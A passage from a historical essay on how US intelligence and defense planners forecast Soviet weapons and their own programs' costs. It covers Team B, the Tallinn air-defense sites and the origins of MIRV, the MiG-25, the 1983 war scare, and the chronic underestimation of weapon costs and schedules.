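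- **Submarine detection:** It had no evidence of a Soviet method for finding submarines without sound, and treated the lack of evidence as a cause for concern. No such method appeared.
- **Spending:** It described an intense build-up that the economy would not restrain, when Soviet leaders had just cut the growth of military spending.

As with the missiles that SAC officers had imagined in barns and monasteries, no search could have disproved the submarine claim.

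Some of the criticism was sound. The agencies had underestimated the ICBM build-up for years, and Team B was right that American assumptions about deterrence were partly to blame. In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence said the two technical panels had contributed constructively. It also found that the NIE discussed Soviet objectives too briefly to be useful. But it thought the choice of members had predetermined the Pipes panel's conclusions, and that the CIA had weakened its own side by sending junior analysts to debate prestigious opponents.

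Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a member of the committee, defended the selection. He argued that the exercise was meant to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to ask people who had disagreed with them. A similar exercise in 1962 would have recruited people who had doubted the missile gap. This is a good argument for letting past critics explain past errors, but having been right about the last error is a poor qualification for predicting the next one. Skeptics picked in 1962 because they had been right about the missile gap would probably have forecast too few ICBMs for 1970.

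The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still recommends the report and argues that American analysts continue to look at each of a rival's weapons programs in isolation, as Team B said analysts did in its time. But considering the programs together does not guarantee a better forecast. Team B did so and concluded that all of them served one plan for victory.

### Did Team B raise the defense budget?

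Team B had little direct effect on the estimates. The Senate committee said press reports were wrong to claim that Team B had completely reversed the 1976 NIE. Air Force intelligence had made arguments similar to Team B's in its dissents for years. Garthoff attributes later shifts toward Team B's view to new evidence. In 1977 and 1978, for example, Soviet missile tests went better than expected, and the agencies concluded that the missiles would soon be accurate enough to destroy Minuteman silos.

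By the late 1970s, U.S. intelligence agencies were overestimating the Soviet threat. In 1978 they expected Minuteman missiles to be vulnerable to a Soviet strike by 1980 or 1981, and public debate turned to a "window of vulnerability". They later found that Soviet missiles were less accurate than they had thought, and in their 1984–85 estimate they moved the date to the early 1990s. Forecasts of warhead numbers were also too high. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008), some projections put the number of Soviet ICBM warheads as high as 14,000 by the mid-1980s. In 1990 the entire Soviet intercontinental force, including submarines and bombers, had 10,700 warheads.

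Team B probably had more influence on public opinion. Details of its report leaked to the newspapers in late 1976, and by February 1978 Moynihan thought its view had gone "from heresy to respectability" in official Washington. Pipes joined Reagan's National Security Council staff in 1981. In *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*, ten years after the exercise, he presented Team B as one reason American strategists gave up the doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

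*Team B: The trillion dollar experiment*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, examines whether the panel contributed to the military build-up of the 1980s. The panel's effect is hard to separate from that of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 or of Reagan's election. The Reagan administration showed little interest in the panel's report. When Pipes asked what the CIA had done with it, nobody in the administration followed up.

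A CIA estimate had a clearer connection to the budget. From 1976 the agency estimated that Soviet military spending was growing by 4 to 5 percent a year, and officials under both Carter and Reagan used the figure to argue for more American spending. In 1982 CIA analysts concluded that the real rate since 1976 had been about 2 percent and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown at all, and the agency told Congress in 1983. Administration spokesmen stopped mentioning the spending gap, but the defense budget kept growing until 1985.

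### The CIA's review of 1989

In April 1989 CIA analysts reviewed the agencies' forecasts of Soviet long-range forces in *Intelligence Forecasts of Soviet Intercontinental Attack Forces*, which Garthoff reprints. Forecasts of total missiles and bombers had been accurate since the early 1970s, mainly because arms control agreements limited the totals and the agencies assumed Moscow would comply.

The agencies had done much worse at predicting how fast the Soviet Union would replace old weapons with new ones. In 1975 they forecast that it would replace over 90 percent of its missiles and bombers by 1985, and it replaced less than 60 percent. They overestimated the rate in every NIE from 1974 to 1986, even in the projections that assumed a low Soviet effort. In *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict*, the estimate for 1984–85, they expected nearly the whole force to be new by the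 mid-1990s. More than a third of the way through that period, the Soviet Union had replaced about 10 percent of its ICBMs.

Of the 17 weapons the agencies had expected to enter service since 1970, ten arrived later than forecast, six on time and one early. The analysts blamed technical problems, Soviet compliance with arms control limits, and their own misunderstanding of what the Soviet military wanted. After missing the Soviet missile build-up of the late 1960s, the agencies had also used its pace to project later growth, but the Soviet Union never added missiles that fast again.

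Even some of the accurate forecasts were right only by luck. In the mid-1970s the agencies got the total number of warheads about right because they expected too many new missiles and too few warheads on each submarine missile. These errors offset each other, so comparing only the totals would not have revealed them.

The analysts recommended that each year's NIE include a comparison with all the forecasts of the previous ten years. The usual comparison, with only the previous year's forecast, makes every change look small and can hide an error that has lasted a decade. Wohlstetter had complained of much the same habit 15 years earlier.

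### Would a simple correction have helped?

The table shows how seven forecasts of Soviet forces would have changed if a planner had halved every estimate. It uses the midpoint where forecasters gave a range. A figure of 1 is a perfect forecast.

| Forecast | Forecast ÷ actual | After halving |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers, mid-1950s | 5 | 2.5 |
| Medium bombers, mid-1950s | Under 0.5 | Under 0.25 |
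| ICBMs for 1963, made in 1960 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Medium-range missiles, made in 1960 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| ICBMs for 1970, made in 1964 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Share of force replaced by 1985, made in 1975 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Backfire bombers for 1984, made by Team B in 1976 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

Halving improves four of the seven forecasts and makes three worse. A different choice of forecasts would change the tally, but no choice that covers all three decades would favor halving throughout. The agencies even overestimated weapons that could reach the United States at the same time as they underestimated those aimed at Europe.

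In 1964 the most recent known error was the missile gap, and correcting for it would have made the new forecast worse. Dividing the forecast of 550 ICBMs by 4.4 to correct for that overestimate would have given 125 for 1970, fewer than the Soviet Union already had.

Planners also could not have relied on discounting the agency with the most to gain from a high forecast. That worked in 1960, but in 1964 the Air Force again had the highest forecast, 600 to 900 ICBMs by mid-1970, and it was the most accurate, though still at least 470 too low.

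The consequences of an error also depend on how planners use the forecast. The underestimates of the 1960s did not leave the United States with too few missiles, because McNamara had stopped sizing the force by the number of Soviet launchers. An underestimate can even lead to more spending. Wohlstetter gave the example of scientists in the early 1950s who underrated ICBMs and hydrogen bombs and therefore thought a large air defense of North America was worth building. A better forecast might have made it look futile.

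In every period after 1961, the most accurate forecasts were those that covered only construction already under way, which meant looking about a year and a half ahead for ICBMs and two and a half years for missile submarines. That was nearly enough notice for ordering more Minutemen, which took 26 months, but far too little for designing a new bomber. For later years, the agencies could at least state their uncertainty. In 1970 they forecast a future Soviet force of 1,350 to 2,100 ICBM launchers. The actual number, 1,601, fell within that range, but Garthoff considers the range too broad to have been of much use.

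## How each side armed against weapons it only expected

Designers of new missiles and aircraft could not wait for satellites to show them the weapons they would face. When underestimating a threat seemed much more dangerous than overestimating it, officials turned to worst-case planning, sizing their forces against the strongest threat that seemed possible rather than the most likely one.

In a passage from his September 1967 speech, reprinted by Arms Control Wonk (2014), McNamara argued that each superpower's build-up, or even "realistically potential actions", would trigger a reaction by the other. He called this the "action-reaction phenomenon" and said it fuels an arms race. The action-reaction model treats each side's weapons mainly as a response to the other's. It is easy to apply in hindsight, because in a long competition nearly every weapon comes after some weapon on the other side.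 It is harder to tell whether the people who ordered a weapon were thinking of the threat, and whether they would have ordered it anyway.

### The launch sites near Tallinn

American analysts expected Soviet missile defenses before they saw any. In April 1960 a U-2 photographed two large radars under construction at Sary Shagan, a test range in Kazakhstan. *Sino-Soviet Air Defense Capabilities Through Mid-1966* (Office of the Historian, 1961) forecast that the Soviet Union would begin at least a limited deployment of missile defenses between 1963 and 1966.

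In July 1964 a satellite returned film of an unfamiliar kind of launch site near Tallinn, the capital of Soviet Estonia, and a similar one near Cherepovets, between Leningrad and Moscow. Neither site had missiles or radars yet. Manteuffel's *An enigma behind the curtain* follows what analysts made of them over the next seven years. In December 1964 the agencies saw persuasive reasons to connect the sites with missile defense but called any judgment premature, and nobody dissented. The Soviets were also building sites around Moscow for a large interceptor that Americans called Galosh, which was clearly an anti-ballistic missile.

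The next year, the agencies disagreed about the purpose of the new sites in the northwest. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses* (1965) described them in its main text as probably a long-range defense against aircraft. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency and the intelligence chiefs of the Army and Air Force thought missile defense was more likely. The Navy's intelligence chief leaned toward air defense but thought the evidence was too thin for a confident judgment.

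Satellite photographs could not show how fast a missile accelerated or how many targets a radar could follow, and Soviet crews could schedule tests for when no satellite was overhead. In February 1966 CIA analysts found a photograph of a missile that seemed to have a cluster of boosters and no wings, which suggested that it was very fast and meant for targets above the atmosphere. In August 1967 they concluded that it was the winged missile they had seen elsewhere, and that a shadow and the camera angle had misled them. Wings are useful only in air, so the missile's main targets had to be aircraft.

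The CIA had other evidence that the sites were for air defense. Their radars were related to older anti-aircraft radars, and many sites were out of range of the large radars that could have tracked incoming warheads. Nobody had found nuclear storage at any of the sites, and most analysts thought a Soviet interceptor would need a nuclear warhead to destroy a warhead in flight.

The 1967 edition of the same estimate, *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses*, includes long dissents on the system. The Defense Intelligence Agency now thought an ABM role unlikely but argued that the evidence could not exclude it. The Air Force believed the system could already defend wide areas against missiles, partly because the Soviet Union had many radars whose purpose Americans did not know. The Navy credited the system with "negligible capabilities" against missiles. The Army and Air Force softened their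 objections each year and dropped them in 1971.

An unsigned CIA memorandum quoted by Manteuffel connected these positions to each service's interests. The Army would run any American ABM, and the Air Force would get a new missile if Soviet defenses looked strong. The Tallinn sites did not face the waters from which the Navy's submarines would fire. The memorandum also gave a more respectable motive for the Air Force, which had the most to lose from underrating a defense because it was responsible for getting its missiles through to their targets.

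By the 1960s the United States planned to send its bombers in at low altitude, where the Soviet Tallinn missile was of little use. It seemed odd for the Soviet Union to spend so much on stopping high-flying bombers, and this was the best argument that Tallinn was an ABM system. In a draft memorandum on missile defense for President Johnson in late 1966, McNamara wrote that this "incongruity" was one reason some analysts believed the system was meant to stop missiles.

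Manteuffel's explanation is lead time. When Soviet engineers began the program, the United States was developing the B-70, a bomber that would fly high at three times the speed of sound. The Kennedy administration gave up the B-70 as a weapon in 1961, but the Soviet program continued. The agencies noted this pattern in 1967, writing that some part of the Soviet defenses was always out of date. They also thought the system was a response to missiles that bombers launch from a distance, so the B-70 was probably not its only target.

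Forecasts for the two systems differed greatly in accuracy:

| Forecast | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defenses possible at 20 to 30 areas by 1975 | 1965 | Moscow only |
| 800 to 3,250 long-range interceptors by mid-1976 | 1966 | 64 |
| 96 launchers around Moscow by 1971 | 1967 | 64 |
| 100 to 125 Tallinn-type complexes by the early 1970s | 1967 | More than 100 |

As with ICBMs, the agencies did best where they could watch crews building, although they were still arguing about what the Tallinn complexes did.

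### What MIRV was for

The surest way to beat a missile defense is to send more warheads than it has interceptors. Decoys might fail if Soviet radars were better than Americans thought, but 100 interceptors that each destroy one warhead cannot stop 150 warheads. MIRVs made this affordable because they let one missile carry several warheads. In November 1964, four months after the film from Tallinn, the Pentagon decided to develop MIRVs for Minuteman and for the Navy's next submarine missile, later named Poseidon.

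Two years later McNamara told Johnson that the United States "must plan our forces on the assumption" that Soviet cities would have some ABM defense by the early 1970s. He calculated as if the Soviet system were as good as Nike-X, the American system then in development, although he believed the Soviet one was far inferior. He planned to deploy Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each and to speed up Poseidon.

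Officials justified MIRV by a Soviet defense they expected, but the idea was older. Leitenberg, in *The Origin of MIRV*, quotes John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, who told the Senate in 1968 that planners had found in 1961 and 1962 that they had more targets than Minuteman missiles. Putting several warheads on each missile would cover them. In 1969 Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird testified that MIRV was not a response to Galosh, because Congress had funded the research before anyone knew of Galosh. Laird's testimony does not settle the matter, because analysts had suspected since 1960 that the Soviet Union was working on some kind of ABM.

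Technology also shaped the development of multiple-warhead missiles. The National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)* summarizes a classified 1976 history that treats 1962 as the key year. By then, American laboratories had designed small thermonuclear warheads, and engineers were working on rocket stages that could put several satellites into different orbits. A similar stage could aim several warheads at different targets. The history also lists the "enhancement of a first-strike capability" among the expected benefits of MIRVs.

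The fullest account is *Making the MIRV* (1975), by the political scientist Ted Greenwood. He argued that the program resulted from technical opportunity, bureaucratic interests, the strategic views of senior officials, and uncertainty about what the Soviet Union was doing. MIRV let the Air Force and Navy hit more targets. It also let McNamara refuse the Air Force more missiles, since each one would carry more warheads, and argue that an ABM system was futile because MIRVs would overwhelm it. Some officers needed persuading, because the Joint Chiefs had preferred a single large warhead. Greenwood still ranked Soviet construction of missile defenses first among the reasons officials embraced MIRV in 1964.

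In 1972 Herbert York, a physicist and former Pentagon research director, thought so many lines of work led to MIRV that no administrative decision could have stopped it. Leitenberg objects that this leaves out the people who chose to deploy it. He notes that Soviet engineers could already release a second vehicle from an orbiting satellite in the early 1960s, but this did not lead them to MIRV. His objection is convincing for deployment, which required visible decisions and a great deal of money. York may still be right that research would have continued.

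The Tallinn sites probably had little effect on the November 1964 decision, when analysts had no idea what the sites were for, but they mattered more afterward. In 1968 a Senate subcommittee that favored more weapons judged that the United States could defeat the Moscow system without MIRV, but urged MIRV because of uncertainty about Tallinn. By May 1969 a government paper in *Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study* concluded that the United States had already built or programmed enough to overwhelm a much larger ABM system than analysts then expected. The Air Force had flown its first MIRV test in August 1968, and Minuteman III eventually cost about $12 billion.

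### The ABM Treaty and the danger to silos

McNamara expected the Soviet Union to react to an American ABM just as the United States was reacting to a Soviet one. His 1966 memorandum estimates American deaths from a Soviet first strike in 1976, with and without a Soviet response to the defense:

| American defense | Cost to build | Deaths if Moscow does nothing | Deaths if Moscow adds missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
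| None | | 100 million | |
| Light | $9.9 billion | 15 million | 90 million |
| Heavy | $19.4 billion | 10 million | 75 million |

The last column assumes 200 additional mobile ICBMs against the light defense and 650 against the heavy one. McNamara called a Soviet failure to respond "a most unrealistic assumption" and warned that the final costs would probably be 50 to 100 percent higher.

Nobody tested this forecast. In September 1967 McNamara argued publicly against a heavy missile defense and, in the same speech, announced a light one against China. Halperin's *The Decision to Deploy the ABM* attributes the decision to bureaucratic and domestic politics. The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two sites each, with 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 agreement cut that to one site each.

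Once the treaty was in force, Soviet missile defense was no longer a reason for MIRV. According to Krepon's *Why MIRV?*, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told Congress in June 1972 that limits on ABMs reduced the incentive to keep deploying offensive weapons. But the Nixon administration kept deploying Minuteman III and Poseidon. The physicist Richard Garwin, whom Leitenberg quotes, remembered officials arguing that Moscow would never accept a ban on a weapon that only the United States had tested.

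Other accounts put more weight on politics. Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) suggests that Nixon and Kissinger could not risk defying the Pentagon and its allies in Congress, and that worries about verifying a ban were hardly decisive. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* attributes MIRV to the arms talks, which limited launchers but not warheads, so the obvious way to add firepower was to put more warheads on each missile. MIRV's supporters gave different reasons at different times, including covering more Soviet targets cheaply, hedging against an ABM, and gaining a bargaining chip (Potter 1977), so the program could continue when one reason no longer held.

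The Soviet Union deployed its own land-based MIRVs in 1974 or 1975, at least three years later than American analysts had forecast. The Russian analysts Alexei Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin argued that American MIRVs pressed Moscow to develop them, according to South Asian Voices' *SAV Review Series*. This link is stronger than the one from the Tallinn defenses to American MIRVs, because the American weapon existed and Soviet planners could see its tests. But the Soviet Union already had missiles large enough to carry many warheads and a strong interest in destroying American silos, so it would probably have built MIRVs eventually.

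MIRVs make silos dangerous because they favor whoever fires first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and each warhead has a 62 percent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. Desmond Ball calculated that figure for a 50-kiloton warhead with an accuracy of an eighth of a mile and a moderately strong silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 1,000 destroys about 620 silos and has no missiles left, while the other side still has about 380.

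If each missile carries three warheads, the attacker can aim two at every silo. The chance of destroying a silo is then

$$1 - (1 - 0.62)^2 \approx 0.856$$

He uses 2,000 warheads, which take 667 missiles, and destroys about 856 silos. He still has 333 missiles with about 1,000 warheads, and his victim has 144 missiles with 432. In general, if a missile carries $m$ warheads, each missile the attacker fires destroys

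$$\frac{m}{2} \times 0.856$$

enemy missiles. That is 0.43 for a single warhead, a losing trade, and 1.28 for three. For a missile with ten warheads it is 4.3.

The calculation leaves out the attacked country's submarines and bombers, which could still retaliate. It also ignores the risk that one warhead's explosion would destroy the next before it arrived. Stronger silos lower the 62 percent, and by the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was building much stronger ones, which made an American first strike harder. Still, both governments took the arithmetic seriously. By the late 1970s, American fears for the Minuteman silos had become known as the "window of vulnerability." According to American Foreign Relations' *Deterrence*, Ronald Reagan campaigned on closing that window. As President he revived the B-1 bomber and backed the Peacekeeper, an accurate missile with up to ten warheads.

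### The B-70, the MiG-25 and the F-15

The B-70 may also have led to the MiG-25, a Soviet interceptor and reconnaissance aircraft that could fly at nearly three times the speed of sound. The B-70 is probably not the full explanation, though popular histories often say that Soviet designers built the MiG-25 to catch it. Soviet leaders approved the MiG-25's full development early in 1962, after Kennedy had cut back the B-70.

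Other historians emphasize the A-12, a secret American spy plane of similar speed, and its successor, the SR-71. Both entered service, unlike the B-70. Soviet designers also had their own uses for such an aircraft. The first MiG-25 to fly, in March 1964, was a reconnaissance version that carried no weapons against bombers. Soviet planners probably expected several fast, high-flying American aircraft, including the B-70.

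American analysts forecast the MiG-25's speed fairly well. In a 1965 estimate, they expected a Soviet interceptor that could cruise at about three times the speed of sound by the early 1970s, and the MiG-25 reached Soviet units in about 1970. They made a larger mistake about how the aircraft could fight. The Soviet Union showed it at a Moscow air display in July 1967, and it set a series of speed and altitude records. Many Western analysts wrongly inferred from its large wings and powerful engines that it was also agile and had a long range. In 1973 the Secretary of the Air Force, Robert Seamans, called it probably the best interceptor in production anywhere.

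By then the Air Force was testing the F-15, a fighter meant to beat any Soviet aircraft in the air. The MiG-25 seems to have hastened and shaped the F-15 without causing it, though some accounts describe the F-15 as the American answer to the MiG-25. The Air Force had begun studying a new fighter in 1965, two years before the air display. Its aircraft were having trouble against smaller, more maneuverable MiGs over Vietnam, and the fighter pilot John Boyd was arguing for a lighter aircraft that could turn and accelerate quickly. After 1967 the Air Force used the MiG-25 to argue for funding and a faster aircraft, and the MiG-25 probably influenced the requirement for a top speed of about two and a half times the speed of sound.

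On September 6, 1976, the Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko flew his MiG-25 to Hakodate, Japan, and asked for asylum in the United States. American and Japanese specialists took the aircraft apart before Japan returned it in crates. They found that the airframe was mostly heavy nickel steel, with much less titanium than Americans had expected. The large wings were there to lift this weight, not to help the plane turn. Its radar was powerful but used vacuum tubes and could not pick out aircraft flying low against the ground. Belenko said that the plane had a short combat range and that pilots had orders not to reach top speed, because doing so could ruin the engines.

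The MiG-25 was good at climbing fast and shooting down high-flying intruders, but it was a poor fighter. The first operational F-15 wing received its aircraft in January 1976, eight months before Belenko defected in a MiG-25. Soviet engineers knew that Americans had examined the plane's radar, so they replaced it with a newer one that could detect aircraft flying below the MiG-25.

### Operation RYaN and the 1983 war scare

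Soviet leaders also planned for an attack that their opponents were not preparing. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, who headed the KGB, the Soviet security service, told a closed meeting that the United States was getting ready for nuclear war. He ordered a worldwide search for signs of a first strike. The operation was called RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack.

The KGB already had a computer model that compared Soviet and American strength. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the outside group that had asked for the Team B exercise, described it in a 1990 report that the government declassified in 2015. The model combined about 40,000 weighted items, including military, economic and political factors, to score Soviet strength relative to an American score of 100. Its operators considered the Soviet Union reasonably safe at 60 or above and dangerously inferior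 below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45.

A single score like this depends heavily on its weights, which its builders based partly on what they thought had decided the Second World War. Even a correct score would measure how strong the United States was, not whether it intended to attack. The Soviet leaders treated a growing American advantage as a warning of war, much as US Air Force analysts in 1961 had treated aggressive Soviet foreign policy as evidence of missiles.

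Officers abroad supplied the other evidence. Moscow asked KGB officers in London to count lighted windows and parked cars at the Ministry of Defence and to watch for unusual blood drives. A list that East German intelligence kept in 1984 had 292 indicators. Such signs are nearly useless alone, because war is rare and late office hours are common. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the chance of attack preparations in a given week is 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that lights burn late in 90 percent of such weeks and in 5 percent of ordinary ones. When an officer sees the lights, the chance of attack preparations is

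$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.9}{0.0001 \times 0.9 + 0.9999 \times 0.05} \approx 0.002$$

or about 1 in 550. Many indicators together would be better evidence if they were independent, but a military exercise or a crisis elsewhere can set off dozens at once.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence, said that he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They reported signs of one anyway because Moscow had asked for them, and Moscow took the reports as confirmation.

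In 1983 Soviet leaders had more concrete reasons to worry. The United States was about to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet officials believed the missiles could reach Moscow within minutes, although the range the Pentagon gave for them fell short of the city. President Reagan announced his missile defense program in March. On September 1 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. Later that month a Soviet warning satellite gave a false alarm of an American missile attack.

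From November 7 to 11, NATO staffs practiced the procedure for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. According to Gordievsky, Moscow sent an urgent message during the exercise, wrongly reporting an alert at American bases. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, saw the activity and advised against raising the American alert in response. He did not know how seriously Moscow was taking the exercise, and a matching alert would have added to the signs the KGB was looking for.

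Officials and historians still disagree about how close this came to war. In 1984 the American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent conflict and that much of the alarm was propaganda. The advisory board disagreed in 1990, writing that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". American documents that the State Department published in 2021 support part of the board's case. They describe an order for some Soviet air units to prepare for the immediate use of nuclear weapons.

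The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argues that records from the Soviet Union's allies show no preparation for war and that RYaN was still mostly a plan in 1983. Sergei Akhromeyev, first deputy chief of the Soviet General Staff in 1983, later said that he did not remember Able Archer. Commanders may still have taken serious precautions during the exercise without political leaders believing that an attack was coming. There is good evidence for the precautions, but little that the leaders nearly ordered a strike.

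Soviet engineers also built Perimeter, a system for passing launch orders to the missile force even if an American strike had killed the leadership. It entered service in 1985, but work on it began in the 1970s, so RYaN did not cause it. Both came from the fear of a sudden strike on Moscow.

### How much the action-reaction model explains

Some critics firmly reject the model. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) argues that the historical record almost always contradicts the idea that the United States drove the arms race, and that American programs since the 1960s have been reactions to other countries' weapons and policies. It points out that Gray put the Soviet Union first in the title of his 1976 book, *The Soviet-American Arms Race*. Harold Brown, Carter's Secretary of Defense, made a similar complaint in 1979, saying that the Soviet Union built weapons whether the United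 States was building or cutting.

The growth of the Soviet ICBM force supports the critics, since it continued for years after the United States stopped adding launchers in 1967. But the critics' account still has one side reacting to the other, only in the opposite direction. It also fits Soviet air defense poorly. In their 1967 estimate, the agencies described each generation of Soviet defenses as a response to American bombers: faster interceptors for faster bombers, a low-altitude missile for low-level tactics, and longer-range defenses, including the Tallinn system, for bombers that could fire from a distance.

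The model works best for weapons built only to defeat a particular kind of enemy weapon, such as an interceptor or a device for getting past one. It works worst for the total size of a force, because that depends more on budgets, rivalry between services, and ideas about how much is enough. MIRV falls in between because it could both overwhelm a defense and destroy more targets.

A country can also react to a weapon that doesn't exist. Sayre Stevens of the CIA criticized a colleague who had designed a hypothetical Soviet ABM that fit the few known facts, shown mathematically that it would work, and then assumed that the Soviet Union was building it. In *'Foretesting' ABM Systems*, Stevens argued that technical intelligence should go no further than identifying what a rival could develop. A design that fits the evidence shows only that the weapon is possible, and a planner who funds a way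 to defeat it can end up creating a real threat to the other side.

Worst-case planning costs much less if officials apply it to research and wait for evidence before they buy. The United States spent about $1.2 billion over five or six years on ways to get missiles past a defense, a tenth of what Minuteman III later cost. Developing MIRV in 1964 was a reasonable precaution because nobody could yet tell what the Tallinn sites were. By August 1967, the CIA had a strong case that they were air defenses. That was a year before the first MIRV flight test and almost three years before the first Minuteman III entered service.

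## Why promised weapons came late, cost more or failed

A planner who pays for research and waits before buying a weapon still relies on forecasts of what it will cost and when it will be ready. American officials got these forecasts badly wrong even though they were predicting the work of their own laboratories and factories, where Soviet secrecy was not an obstacle.

### Early estimates against later costs

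*Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (Marshall and Meckling 1962), which RAND had circulated in 1959, compared early and late estimates of the production cost of 22 American aircraft and missiles. On average, the latest estimate of a weapon's cost per unit was 6.5 times the earliest, or 4.1 times without one missile whose estimate rose almost 58-fold.

Some of that growth was not the estimators' fault, because prices rose and the services usually bought fewer weapons than planned. Smaller orders raise the cost of each weapon because factories get more efficient as they build more. Two RAND analysts, Eugene Brussell and Robert Summers, separately corrected the figures for both effects.

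| Weapons | Number | Average factor, uncorrected | After the two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo aircraft and tankers | 4 | 1.3 | 1.2 and 1.2 |
| Fighters | 9 | 2.4 | 1.7 and 1.8 |
| Bombers | 3 | 4.5 | 2.7 and 3.4 |
| Missiles | 6 | 17.1 | 4.1 and 6.4 |
| All | 22 | 6.5 | 2.4 and 3.2 |

Marshall and Meckling thought the differences came from technical novelty. A new cargo aircraft normally used engines already flying on other aircraft, while the missiles of the 1950s needed guidance computers and rocket engines that nobody had built before. Technical experts sorted the 22 programs by the size of the technical advance each involved. The average corrected factor was 1.3 or 1.4 for small advances, 1.7 or 1.8 for medium ones, and 3.4 or 5.0 for large ones. The experts sorted the programs afterward, so they may have remembered which ones had run into trouble.

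The ten weapons with usable records also entered service late, by two years on average and five at worst, and their development took 1.5 times as long as promised. None was late because the Pentagon spent less than it had planned. If development takes 1.5 times as long as promised, a bomber that the Air Force ordered in 1955 and expected in 1962 would arrive in 1965 or 1966, so its designers should have planned for the Soviet defenses of those years.

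Performance came much closer to the forecasts than cost or schedule did, because the services penalized contractors more heavily for a slow aircraft than for a late or expensive one. The common claim that a weapon is "technically feasible" is almost impossible to disprove, because engineers with enough time and money can build nearly anything that does not break a physical law. The claim is not very informative without a date and a price.

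### Correcting an estimate

Suppose a contractor offers 500 missiles of a new type for $1 million each, or $500 million in total. If the design is a large technical advance, the lower of the two corrections suggests multiplying by 3.4, which gives

$$3.4 \times 500 = 1{,}700$$

million dollars. Three of the ten estimates behind that average came from late in development, when engineers already knew much more. Without them the average is 4.4 and the corrected total is $2.2 billion.

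This corrects the average error but not the variation between programs. The ten programs' factors ranged from 0.8 to 7.0, so the missiles might cost anywhere from $400 million to $3.5 billion. An official comparing them with a bomber should treat both costs as ranges, which may overlap too much for the official to choose on cost. The correction would also stop working if contractors learned of it and bid lower to compensate.

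Summers (1965) extended this work in *Cost estimates as predictors of actual weapon costs* with 68 estimates from 22 weapon systems. In *Cost Estimates as Predictors of Actual Costs*, Summers (1967) reported that actual costs had sometimes reached five or ten times the estimate, and that estimates from the start of a program were especially unreliable. Harman (1971) compared the 1950s with the 1960s in *Acquisition Cost Experience and Predictability* and found essentially no net change in the process, though the cost factor was somewhat lower in the later decade.

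### Why the errors ran in one direction

Nearly all these mistakes were too optimistic, whereas honest mistakes should sometimes be too pessimistic as well. Marshall and Meckling blamed incentives. Most military contracts paid the contractor's costs plus a fee, so a firm that won with a low estimate lost little when the cost rose. The service that wanted the weapon had to persuade the Pentagon and Congress, so it had no reason to ask for a higher figure.

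The same habits continued after the 1950s. In 1984 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programs for Congress, found that the Army had left $350 million out of its cost estimate for the Apache helicopter. GAO also noted that estimators could lower their cost estimates by assuming low technical risk.

Estimates for the chosen weapons would be somewhat too optimistic even if everyone were honest. If five firms sincerely estimate what a weapon will cost and the Air Force picks the lowest estimate, it will usually pick a firm that guessed too low. The same thing happens when the Pentagon chooses among programs by comparing what each promises for the money.

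Design changes added to the error in cost estimates. Estimators priced the original design, but a guidance system expected to weigh a few hundred pounds might turn out to weigh a ton, or a program planned around 15 test missiles might need 45. Marshall and Meckling believed that such changes caused more error than mispricing a fixed design, though they could not separate the two effects. Some changes came from intelligence. If analysts raised their estimate of Soviet defenses, a bomber needed extra equipment to get past them, so overestimating those defenses could make an American weapon more expensive.

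A weapon could also meet its forecast and still be a poor purchase. Around 1950, planners were funding intercontinental cruise missiles and did not foresee that lighter warheads would soon make ICBMs practical.

### The nuclear-powered aircraft

A nuclear-powered aircraft would use a reactor instead of burning fuel to supply heat to its jet engines, so it could stay up for days. The Army Air Forces began paying for studies in May 1946. General Electric designed an engine that blew air straight through the reactor, while Pratt & Whitney used liquid metal to carry heat from the reactor to the engine.

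In both designs, the crew needed very heavy shielding from radiation, and the engines could lift it only if the reactor ran hot enough. General Electric expected 26,000 pounds of thrust from one version of its power plant, with air entering the turbine at 1,500°F, and 42,000 pounds from another at 1,700°F. The hotter version would produce about 60 percent more thrust, but it needed more advanced reactor fuel elements.

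Between 1955 and 1957 the Air Force flew a modified B-36 bomber 47 times with a working reactor on board. Aviation Week's *1958*, the magazine's look back at its own coverage, reports that the reactor weighed 35,000 pounds and that the crew sat in a 12-ton compartment lined with lead and rubber. The reactor did not power the engines, and the program never flew an aircraft on nuclear power. It had cost $1.04 billion by the time GAO audited it.

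The dates that officials gave along the way, most of which appear in the same audit, show how the forecast moved:

| Date of forecast | Forecast | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| December 1950 | Engine for a subsonic aircraft by 1956 or 1957 | 6 to 7 |
| April 1952 | Flight test in 1956 or 1957 | 4 to 5 |
| March 1955 | Bombers in service in 1963 | 8 |
| Mid-1956 | First flight about 1960 | 4 |
| April 1957 | First flight in late 1963 or 1964 | 6 to 7 |
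| July 1959 | No dependable military use before about 1970 | 11 |

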